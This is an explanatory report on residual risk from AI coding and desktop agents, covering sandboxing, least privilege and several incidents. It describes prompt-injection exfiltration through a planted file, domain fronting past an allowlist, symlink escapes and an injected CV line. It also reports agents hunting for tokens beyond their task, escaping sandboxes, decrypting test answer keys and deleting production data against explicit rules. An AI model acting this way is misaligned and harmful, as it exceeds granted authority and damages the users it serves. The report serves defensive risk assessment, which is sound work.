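# Residual risk of AI coding and desktop agents: judging what remains after sandboxing and least privilege

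## What residual risk means and how these agents cause loss

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edits files, runs commands and uses developer tools to complete a software task. A desktop agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, works with a person's files, browser, applications and online accounts. Both save labour because nobody has to take each step by hand. For the same reason, both can delete a folder or send a message when nobody wanted them to.

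The usual protections come from older computer security. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach, and software outside the model enforces those limits. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Together with human approvals and backups, these measures reduce the losses an agent can cause but do not eliminate them. Security and safety engineers call the risk that remains residual risk, and a small organisation without a security team has to decide whether it can accept it.

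### Risk before and after treatment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reprints ISO's vocabulary unchanged, has a more practical note under the definition: people usually express a risk through its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. A scenario can combine these parts. Suppose a design studio gives a coding agent write access to its shared drive. The agent deletes a current client's folder, the studio loses three weeks of work, and the owner guesses that this might happen once in five hundred such tasks. The owner's guess counts as a likelihood because ISO's use of the term covers subjective judgements as well as measurements, in words or in figures.

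ISO's "level of risk" combines consequence and likelihood, but the definition doesn't prescribe how. Many people multiply them, which is useful for comparing scenarios but hides the size of the possible loss, which a small firm needs to know. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £1,000 and a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of losing £1 million both come to £10, but only the £1 million loss can close the business.

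ISO defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means any process that modifies the risk. The *residual risk* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three definitions from NIST and other US government publications. Two of them amount to ISO's, with "security measures" or "controls/countermeasures" in place of treatment. The third is stricter: "Risk that remains after risk responses have been documented and performed." Under that definition, the risk that remains after a firm turns on a sandbox is not residual risk until the firm has also documented that response.

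ISO notes that residual risk can include risk nobody has identified, and that controls do not always have the effect people intend or assume. An estimate made by listing known scenarios and reducing the risk of each to account for its control will therefore tend to be too low.

In its *residual risk* (2013) entry, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, separates the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has applied all of theirs. This distinction fits AI agents well. An agent's vendor trains the model, builds the sandbox and publishes failure rates, which roughly describe the risk left after the vendor's own measures. The customer then chooses which folders to connect, which accounts to link and what to back up. These choices can leave a firm with more risk than it would expect from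 the vendor's figures if it connects its entire drive, or far less if it gives the agent a single folder of copies.

NIST's *risk response* entry lists four basic ways to treat a risk: accepting, avoiding, mitigating, and sharing or transferring it. ISO divides them more finely. The studio could avoid the risk by never connecting the client drive. It could mitigate the risk with read-only access, which lowers the likelihood of a deletion, and a nightly backup, which lowers the consequence. It could transfer part of the risk through insurance or a contract, although an insurer's payment would not restore a client's files. Or it could accept the risk, which for ISO means making an informed decision to take it, then monitoring and reviewing it, so carrying on without having considered the risk does not count as acceptance.

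Treating a risk can also create new ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Cowork, whose early versions ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The isolation that contained the agent also blocked customers' security-monitoring software, so their security teams could not see what happened inside.

ISO's vocabulary and NIST's entries on residual risk and risk response use the words "acceptable" and "tolerable" rather than "manageable", and leave each organisation to set the threshold. Here, a remaining risk is manageable if the organisation can survive, notice and recover from its worst credible loss, and a named person has accepted the risk. That person corresponds to ISO's "risk owner", who has both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. In a firm of five people, this is normally whoever can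 also switch the agent off.

### One task from request to result

Anthropic's developer documentation traces a short coding task from start to finish. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of program code and the tests are small programs that check it. The software around the model, often called the harness, sends the model this request along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation.

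For such a request, the model usually plans roughly what a programmer would do: run the tests, read the errors, find the relevant code, change it, and run the tests again. Nothing has happened on the machine yet. The model then produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case the command that runs the tests. The harness runs the command and returns the result, which is three failures. The model next requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. It then requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call. One sentence from the user has led to four rounds of model output, and the user need not have intervened in any of them.

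OpenAI's Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness appends each tool's output to the prompt and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. This matters for security because the model bases its next output on the prompt. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Messages in the prompt have a role, such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give them.

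The model only produces text, and the damage happens when the harness acts on it, so a check placed between the two can stop an action before it runs. Anything a tool returns, such as a web page, an email or a stranger's document, goes into the same prompt as the user's request. When a long session nears the prompt's maximum length, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A user who typed "leave the 2024 folder alone" two hours ago cannot be sure the model still has that instruction.

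Coding agents and desktop agents share this loop but differ in what they can act on. Claude Code can access the project's files and run any command its user could run from the terminal. Much of its work is editing text files, and it saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edits. These copies can't be used to undo changes to remote databases or live websites.

A desktop agent works more often on things that have no such copy. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Cowork first tries a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If that fails, it uses a browser, and as a last resort it controls the screen by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. With screen control, there is no sandbox between the model and the applications. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* divides all these tools into those that read and those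 that write, and attributes the potential impact almost entirely to what the agent can see and what it is allowed to do. Isolating the computer that runs the agent's code does not change either of these.

The users also differ. A developer can usually tell when a proposed command will delete files. Anthropic's engineers concluded that an office worker should not be expected to judge such commands, and that a fixed boundary suits that user better than repeated approval requests.

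### Five causes of loss

Claude Code's auto mode hands approvals to a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake, overeager behaviour, prompt injection and a misaligned model. The company's account of containment also lists the user as a possible cause.

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's own defences, emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude Code to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. In 25 repetitions, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instruction came from the user. A malicious employee could give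 the agent the same instruction without being sent a phishing email. People can also be careless about the access they grant. An unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

An agent can cause loss through an honest mistake, without an attacker or a careless user. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026. Dropbox still had the files. "Rogue" is the wrong word for this sort of error, which a file path can be enough to cause. Tom's Hardware's *Claude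 Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how an agent, asked for a backup, ran a delete command on what it took to be a misplaced copy. The path was written in Unix style on a Windows machine and pointed to the developer's own profile folder. The story rests on a single Reddit post, but path errors of this kind are ordinary.

An overeager agent interprets the user's goal correctly but goes further in pursuing it than the user would allow. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking permission, searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens that might work. No one had told it to, and the tokens could have belonged to a different job. The log includes only behaviour that somebody noticed, so it can illustrate the kinds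 of behaviour that occur but is weak evidence of how often they occur.

These cases can be hard to separate from honest mistakes. When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel the job with the most similar name, it has made a mistake and also acted on a guess. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Clearer labels on test and live systems reduce mistakes, but they do little to stop an agent that has correctly identified the live system and found a password for it.

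In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. An outside report to Anthropic described a malicious file in a Cowork user's working folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. Such an attack can do harm only if the agent both reads material from sources its user doesn't trust and can take actions that would hurt the user. Removing either condition makes the attack much harder.

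The remaining cause is a model that pursues an aim of its own. A hypothetical example is an agent that, while tidying a server, turns off the activity log to hide what else it is doing. Anthropic wrote in the first half of 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, but that statement covers only its own models at that date, not later ones. The closest behavior it reported was models escaping a sandbox to finish their task, or working out which test they were taking and decrypting the answer key. Those models were still pursuing the user's goal, or at least the goal set by the test, in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

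The cause of a loss hardly affects its size. As Anthropic points out, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether a user, a resourceful model or an attacker is behind the attempt. But how likely a loss is depends a lot on the cause. Mistakes and overeager actions occur at some rate per task, which a firm can track over a few months of use. An attacker chooses when to act and tries different wording after a failure, so a firm can learn little from a year without incidents about what will happen when someone targets it.

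### The NCSC's argument about prompt injection

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues for treating prompt injection as permanent. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the best-known flaw in web security.

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a web form asks for a surname, and the site's program inserts the answer directly into a command that looks it up. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the surname separately. The database never treats the supplied text as a command, whatever characters it contains. This protection works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on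 recognising them.

A language model does not separate instructions from data as a database does. David C's example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling it to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The same happens in Codex's agent loop, where each tool result is added to the prompt that already holds the user's request. Roles tell the model which text to weigh more heavily, but they don't make it impossible for a CV to act as an instruction.

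Developers try to counter prompt injection by scanning for attempts, training models to prioritize real instructions over instruction-like text in data, and marking which parts of a prompt are data. David C argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be the wrong place for a language model.

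He writes in one place that attacks "may never be totally mitigated" and in another that they "will remain a residual risk". His argument supports only the first, more cautious claim. Models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, so nobody can guarantee that they will always keep the two apart. But this does not show that they often confuse them, since models learn many distinctions from training that nobody built in, some of them very reliably.

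On one 2026 benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. Results like these are evidence that agents can resist planted text. But the NCSC's point still holds, because a small likelihood is still a residual risk, and testers can only count the attacks they tried.

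David C's claim would be seriously weakened if someone could show why planted text cannot change what the system does, as they can with parameterised queries. Some researchers are looking for that assurance outside the model. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich on designing systems to resist injection, and he recommends ordinary, predictable software safeguards that limit an agent's actions whatever the model produces. If such designs work, his claim would still be true of the model but would matter much less for the product around it.

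A risk can remain large even when a complete remedy exists. SQL injection had one, but attacks still peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, because few websites had protected themselves. The Record lists Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the victims. Risks that have no complete remedy can still be bearable. Businesses have always employed people whom a plausible email can fool, and they cope by limiting what any one employee can pay or sign.

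David C passes on a similar rule for agents, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers could still summarise it, but while doing so it could not pay an invoice or open the client folder, because no stranger may do those things. The rule's author admits that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", and much of what a small firm wants from a desktop agent is for it to read incoming mail and act on it.

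## What a sandbox stops and what it lets through

The sandbox is the most common of the ordinary, predictable safeguards that David C recommends, and the best-known coding agents now include one. Operating systems already control which files a program can open and which connections it can make. A sandbox uses these controls to give the agent's commands less access than the user's other programs have.

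The operating system applies the same file restrictions to a command regardless of why it is run. A sandbox therefore works equally well whatever causes a harmful action, as long as the action crosses the sandbox's boundary. It allows actions inside the boundary, however much damage they do.

### One command, followed through the sandbox

Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code runs commands in its sandbox. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete old log files. The model produces a tool call containing a shell command. Claude Code compares the text of the command with the user's permission rules, which can block it or require approval. If the command passes, Claude Code runs it inside the sandbox, along with any programs the command launches.

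From then on, the operating system enforces the limits. It checks the location of any file the command tries to create, change or delete. The command can write to the working directory (the folder where the user started the agent) and its subfolders, a temporary folder, and any folders the user has added. A write anywhere else fails, and the model receives the error as a tool result. Some files in the working directory are also protected, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens, because a command that could edit them could give itself wider access later.

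A sandbox applies the same limits however a command is worded, which is its main advantage over a list of forbidden commands. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that got round a ban on the "git" command by calling the same functions from a Python script. A limit on where files can be written would have applied to both the command and the script.

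Claude Code's default limits on reading are much looser. A sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys, unless the user blocks access to those files.

A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a small program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to relay traffic. On Linux, the command has no network connection of its own, and on a Mac, the system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. If the command tries to download a software package, the proxy checks the site's name against an egress allowlist, the list of destinations the command may contact. The list starts empty, so Claude Code normally asks the user about each new site or, in auto mode, has its second AI model review the request. A user who doesn't want these questions can turn on a strict allowlist, and the proxy then refuses every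 site that isn't on it.

The proxy doesn't normally decrypt the traffic. It checks where the command is sending something but not what it is sending.

All of this applies only to shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead, so the Read tool may still be able to read a file that the sandbox hides from commands. Screen control and connectors running on the user's machine are also outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a wider boundary for Codex that covers its built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises users to put all of Claude Code inside a boundary, because the shell sandbox alone isn't sufficient.

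### What the agent shares with the computer

Sandboxes differ mostly in how much of the kernel they expose to the agent. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and hardware. An agent that exploits a flaw in it may be able to take over the whole machine.

With operating-system sandboxes, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux, the agent's commands run on the computer's own kernel with fewer rights than usual. A container gives a program its own set of files and tools but still uses the computer's kernel. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one, which handles most requests itself and passes on only a limited range. A virtual machine has a separate kernel running on simulated hardware, and a microVM is a stripped-down version that starts faster.

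| Type | Kernel | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer's own | Almost no delay, little set-up |
| Container | The computer's own | Short start-up, moderate set-up |
| gVisor | A substitute, which passes some requests on | Similar start-up to a container |
| Virtual machine | Separate | Must boot a full system; most set-up, unless the vendor supplies it |

Running an agent in a virtual machine can make it less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside one, so Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault if the virtual machine failed.

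More separation is generally safer, but the type of sandbox alone doesn't determine how safe a product is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran the same short data-analysis program in five products and counted the different kinds of request that reached the host computer's kernel. As one would expect, the container product, Daytona, made the most, with 62 kinds, followed by gVisor with 41 and the three products based on microVMs with between 8 and 25.

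Andronchik and Lokhmakov then checked 14 kernel features that attackers have used to gain control of a computer or escape from a container. Code running in gVisor could reach 5 of them. Among the microVM products, code could reach 7 in E2B, 11 in microsandbox and 12 in Arrakis. In Daytona it could reach 11. Arrakis had made the fewest kinds of request in the first test but did worst in the second, slightly behind an ordinary container. Being able to reach a feature does not mean an attack would succeed, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into one ranking. Still, their results make it hard to defend choosing a product because it is marketed as using virtual machines.

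### Which agents switch one on, and who uses them

Codex sandboxes its commands by default, and network access is off unless the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. These defaults also apply on Windows, where OpenAI built its own sandbox because it found no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The later of its two Windows designs runs commands under separate local user accounts and controls their network access with firewall rules (InfoQ, 2026). The Linux sandbox has changed since 2025, when Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* found Codex using Landlock. OpenAI's 2026 instructions ask Linux users to install bubblewrap.

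Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. The user has to turn it on with the command "/sandbox" or in a settings file. On Windows, it works only if Claude Code runs inside WSL2, a Linux system that Microsoft provides within Windows. Even with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless someone has also changed a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead. By contrast, Anthropic's Cowork and Claude Code's cloud sessions automatically run code in a virtual machine.

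A quick test is a better way to check that the sandbox is working than looking at a settings screen. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a command that creates an empty file in the user's home folder. If the file appears, and the user hasn't deliberately made that folder writable, commands are running without the sandbox. Claude has to run the command, since commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox.

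Some commands can also run outside the sandbox while it is on. Docker, which developers use to run containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from inside it. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model can propose running it again outside. In the ordinary manual mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. Users can also list commands that always run outside. Anthropic warns that a broad entry can undo the protection, because if it covers a program that runs scripts from the working directory, the agent can write a script and run it with the user's full access. Strict sandbox mode turns off the retries but leaves the list in force.

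Many people run no sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 of them (38.2%) currently ran one, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried. Among those without one, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Former and current users complained most often about networking and having to set up all their tools again, although 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

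Prasakis recruited through his own contacts, a Zurich start-up community and a university course, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so a typical office would probably do worse. But 26 respondents used Codex, and some may have had a sandbox running without knowing it. A firm can't use the results to estimate what share of users are unprotected, but they are good evidence that even technical people often don't switch on optional protection.

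### Damage inside the permitted workspace

An agent that edits files needs permission to write to them, and the same permission usually allows it to delete them. Anthropic says that under every option it offers, the agent can still change the contents of a writable project folder. If a firm gives an agent its whole client drive as a workspace, even the strongest virtual machine won't protect the files on that drive from the agent, because they are all inside the boundary.

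In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The fullest account, in Russian, is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of the project. An existing script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there.

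The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, 7,332 of them from the old copy. The deletions also damaged the Git folder that held the history of the project's code, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer that it had broken something. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the Reddit post has since disappeared.

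The agent was probably running without a sandbox. The project was on Windows, where Claude Code's commands run unsandboxed outside WSL2, and even in WSL2 the user would have had to turn the sandbox on. This is an inference from the product's design, because Antipov doesn't report the developer's setup.

It is less clear that a sandbox would have saved the files. If the developer started the agent in the live project's folder, as is usual, the sandbox would have allowed the deletions because commands can write there. It would have helped only if the agent had been working in a separate folder that contained just the mirror. The Git history would have been exposed too. Claude Code's sandbox protects a few files in the Git folder that could be used to run code, but it leaves most of the history writable because the agent needs to add to it. By contrast, InfoQ reports that OpenAI's first Windows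 sandbox for Codex protected Git's folders even inside the workspace.

Cowork offers finer limits, letting a folder be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last setting would stop an agent from emptying a folder, but the agent could still fill a spreadsheet with wrong figures. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tests YoloFS, a file system that holds changes back until the user has reviewed them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS corrected their own errors in 8, and it held every change for review. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with it as without it, and needed less attention from the user. Eleven tasks are too few to give a failure rate, but the approach suits the September case well, since a list of 55,550 pending deletions would be hard to miss.

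### Data leaving through a permitted address

The sandbox was working when a planted file made Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork can't function without contacting Anthropic, so api.anthropic.com was on its allowlist. The proxy checked the destination against that list and allowed the upload.

Anthropic concluded that it had wrongly thought of its allowlist as a set of safe destinations, when each entry also grants the use of everything the destination offers. At api.anthropic.com, that included storing files in any customer's account, provided the request carried that customer's key. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy opens requests to that address and passes only those that carry the session's own credential, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. It has to be inside the virtual machine because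 Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program.

Anthropic could fix this because it owned the service at the other end, but a customer who adds github.com to the allowlist can't do the same. Anyone can open a GitHub account and upload code there, so Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains like this one can create a path for stealing data. If a stranger could receive uploads through an account at an allowed address, restricting traffic to that address protects against accidental connections elsewhere but does little against theft.

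A program can also get past the name check, because the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. It gives the name of an approved site when it opens the connection, then asks for a different site on the same hosting service inside the encrypted traffic. This is called domain fronting. Inspecting encrypted traffic would expose it, but that requires a custom proxy with its own security certificate, which few firms without technical staff could maintain.

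By design, a sandbox also lets the user's prompts and the files that Claude reads go to Anthropic, or whichever company hosts the model.

### Why the phishing exercise needed a hard limit

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because Claude Code had not departed from them. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

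Either of two limits in the environment would have stopped the agent from sending the credentials, without relying on a judgment about whether the request was genuine. If the sandbox had blocked the folder containing the credentials, the agent would have had nothing to send. If it had blocked the outside address, the agent could have read the credentials but not sent them.

Anthropic slightly overstates the case in calling this the only defence that holds. A checking model could be set to block any upload of credentials, whoever requested it, and would probably catch many. But it would sometimes fail, because it would have to recognise credentials that the agent had encoded, as the prompt instructed. The argument is sound if the aim is a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising credentials.

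With its default settings, Claude Code's sandbox would have given only part of this protection, because those settings let commands read credential files. The outside address would not have been on the allowlist, but in manual mode Claude Code would have asked the employee whether to allow it, and the employee already believed the task was legitimate. To rely on the sandbox here, a firm would need to block the credential files, or keep credentials out of the agent's reach altogether, and set the allowlist to refuse unknown addresses without asking.

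### Links that point outside a folder

The junctions in the September deletion have equivalents on every operating system. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder, wherever it is. If a folder called "invoices" contains a link named "archive" to the user's private documents folder, a program that opens "invoices/archive" opens the private documents folder.

This is a problem for any check based on the written path, because "invoices/archive" appears to be inside "invoices". The software has to follow the link first, then check the real location. Anthropic says it had to avoid the reverse order in Cowork, because a link in an approved folder could then lead the agent out of that folder.

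Claude Code had a subtler version of the fault. According to Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, a copy of a published security advisory, a sandboxed command could create a link in the workspace that pointed outside it. The command itself couldn't write through the link, but Claude Code's main program, which ran outside the sandbox, could later write to a path that included the link, placing the file outside the workspace. This can happen wherever a sandbox contains the agent's commands but not the agent software itself, which is one practical reason to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine when it works unattended.

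### Project settings that ran before consent

Developers often download other people's projects to inspect them, and Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Three of them let code run before the user had consented.

In the simplest case, the downloaded project contained a Claude Code settings file that defined a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a given moment. Claude Code read this file at startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the project. An attacker could therefore run a command on the developer's computer as soon as the developer opened the folder. The model was not involved, so neither better training nor closer attention to its output would have prevented the attack.

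Anthropic fixed this by delaying the reading of a project's settings until the user accepts the folder. That decision now matters more, because accepting the folder activates the project's hooks, which run outside the shell sandbox with the user's full access. Someone who only wants to read a stranger's project is safer opening it in an ordinary text editor, or in a virtual machine with nothing else in it.

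Settings can also carry an attack from one session to the next. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which encloses all of Claude Code, requires the user to make Claude Code's configuration folder writable. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to that folder could leave a hook that runs without any sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. It advises blocking the sensitive files individually and, after an unattended run, reviewing whatever remained writable.

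### Flaws in the sandbox software

All sandboxes are software, and some have flaws that let the agent's code break out. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), gVisor and the Linux filter seccomp, all old and widely used, were dependable, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. For a small firm, the protections built into an operating system, or an established virtual machine, are therefore likely to be more reliable than something a contractor builds specially.

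Even established isolation software needs fixes, and sandbox products have to adopt them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when researchers coordinated disclosure of a flaw with the software's developers, a fix was usually available immediately. Sandbox products built on that software took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. The default setup of self-hosted E2B used a component that nobody had updated for 399 days. Outsiders couldn't see which version E2B's own cloud service was running. Customers can't inspect the code, but they can ask the vendor when it last updated the isolation software, and a vague answer is a reason for concern.

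A sandbox may have no published vulnerabilities because few people have looked for them. No one has published a vulnerability in libkrun, the software underneath microsandbox, but it also had no regular automated testing for flaws and no academic study. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore leave it out of their vulnerability ranking.

Some designers do not try to address escape. Vyskočil and colleagues, whose Terok system runs coding agents in containers, treat the agent as untrusted but assume that the computer's kernel and the container software will keep it contained. This is a reasonable starting point for a small firm doing ordinary work, because the losses described so far did not require an escape. The agent deleted files it had permission to delete, or sent data to an address it had permission to contact.

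The assumption that a sandbox will hold is about the agent as well as the software, and agents have already broken it. Prasakis cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, got out of its sandbox and onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, illustrates how stronger models weaken assumptions about containment. A firm that relies on a sandbox should therefore review that decision when it changes the model, even if nothing else changes.

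## Limiting permissions, credentials and tools

An agent can delete a database on another company's server without escaping from its sandbox if it has a network connection to the server and a key that permits the deletion. A sandbox can block the connection, but a firm that wants the agent to work with that server has to allow it. From then on, the key determines what the agent can do there, and the sandbox will not prevent a deletion that the key permits.

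Least privilege limits what the agent's keys can do, so it also protects systems outside the sandbox. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its database in April 2026 because one key could do far more than anyone there realised.

### How PocketOS lost its database

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage behind a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

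The agent looked for an API token, which is a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the Railway account. The agent used it to delete the production database, which customers relied on, in a single request that took nine seconds. Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the database, so the request deleted them too.

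The deletion required several permissions. The agent could read files unrelated to its task, and one of them held a working token. That token worked in production as well as staging, and it authorized deletions as well as domain operations. Railway's API then deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. The request would have failed if the token had been narrower or had not been in that file.

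Crane's account does not mention a sandbox. A sandbox that hid the file would have helped, but an egress allowlist probably would not, because the staging environment was also on Railway and the agent may well have needed to reach it. The project's instructions told the agent never to guess and never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but these rules did not stop it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, rightly warns against treating such a "confession" as an explanation, since a model can give fluent reasons for its actions whether or not they are true.

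Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disagrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers could already limit a token to one project or to one environment within it. He concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. But he describes limits on where a token works, and doesn't say that they also limit which operations it allows. A token limited to staging would have protected the database, but one for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data. A firm creating a token should therefore check both where it works and which operations it allows.

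PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. He wrote his post that weekend, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover more data. On 27 April he wrote that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026), and Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies confirm it. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than his original post suggests.

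PocketOS could not have counted on this. After another customer's volume disappeared on 13 April, a Railway employee told the customer on the company's support forum that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to such deletions.

### Inherited authority and the confused deputy

PocketOS's agent could use the domain token because the token was on the machine, even though nobody had given it to the agent for its task. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for the powers a program has because of where it runs, whether or not its task needs them. If a developer logs in to a cloud service and then starts an agent in the same terminal window, every command the agent runs can usually use that login.

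Environment variables, the named settings that the operating system hands to each program a user starts, are a common way to pass on such powers. Developers often keep passwords in them. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, with secrets in its environment variables. The secrets leaked in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, nothing leaked in ten further runs, and the agent still completed every task. Ten runs in an artificial setting cannot show how often agents leak secrets in ordinary work. The second result is more general, because no model can leak a secret it has no way to reach.

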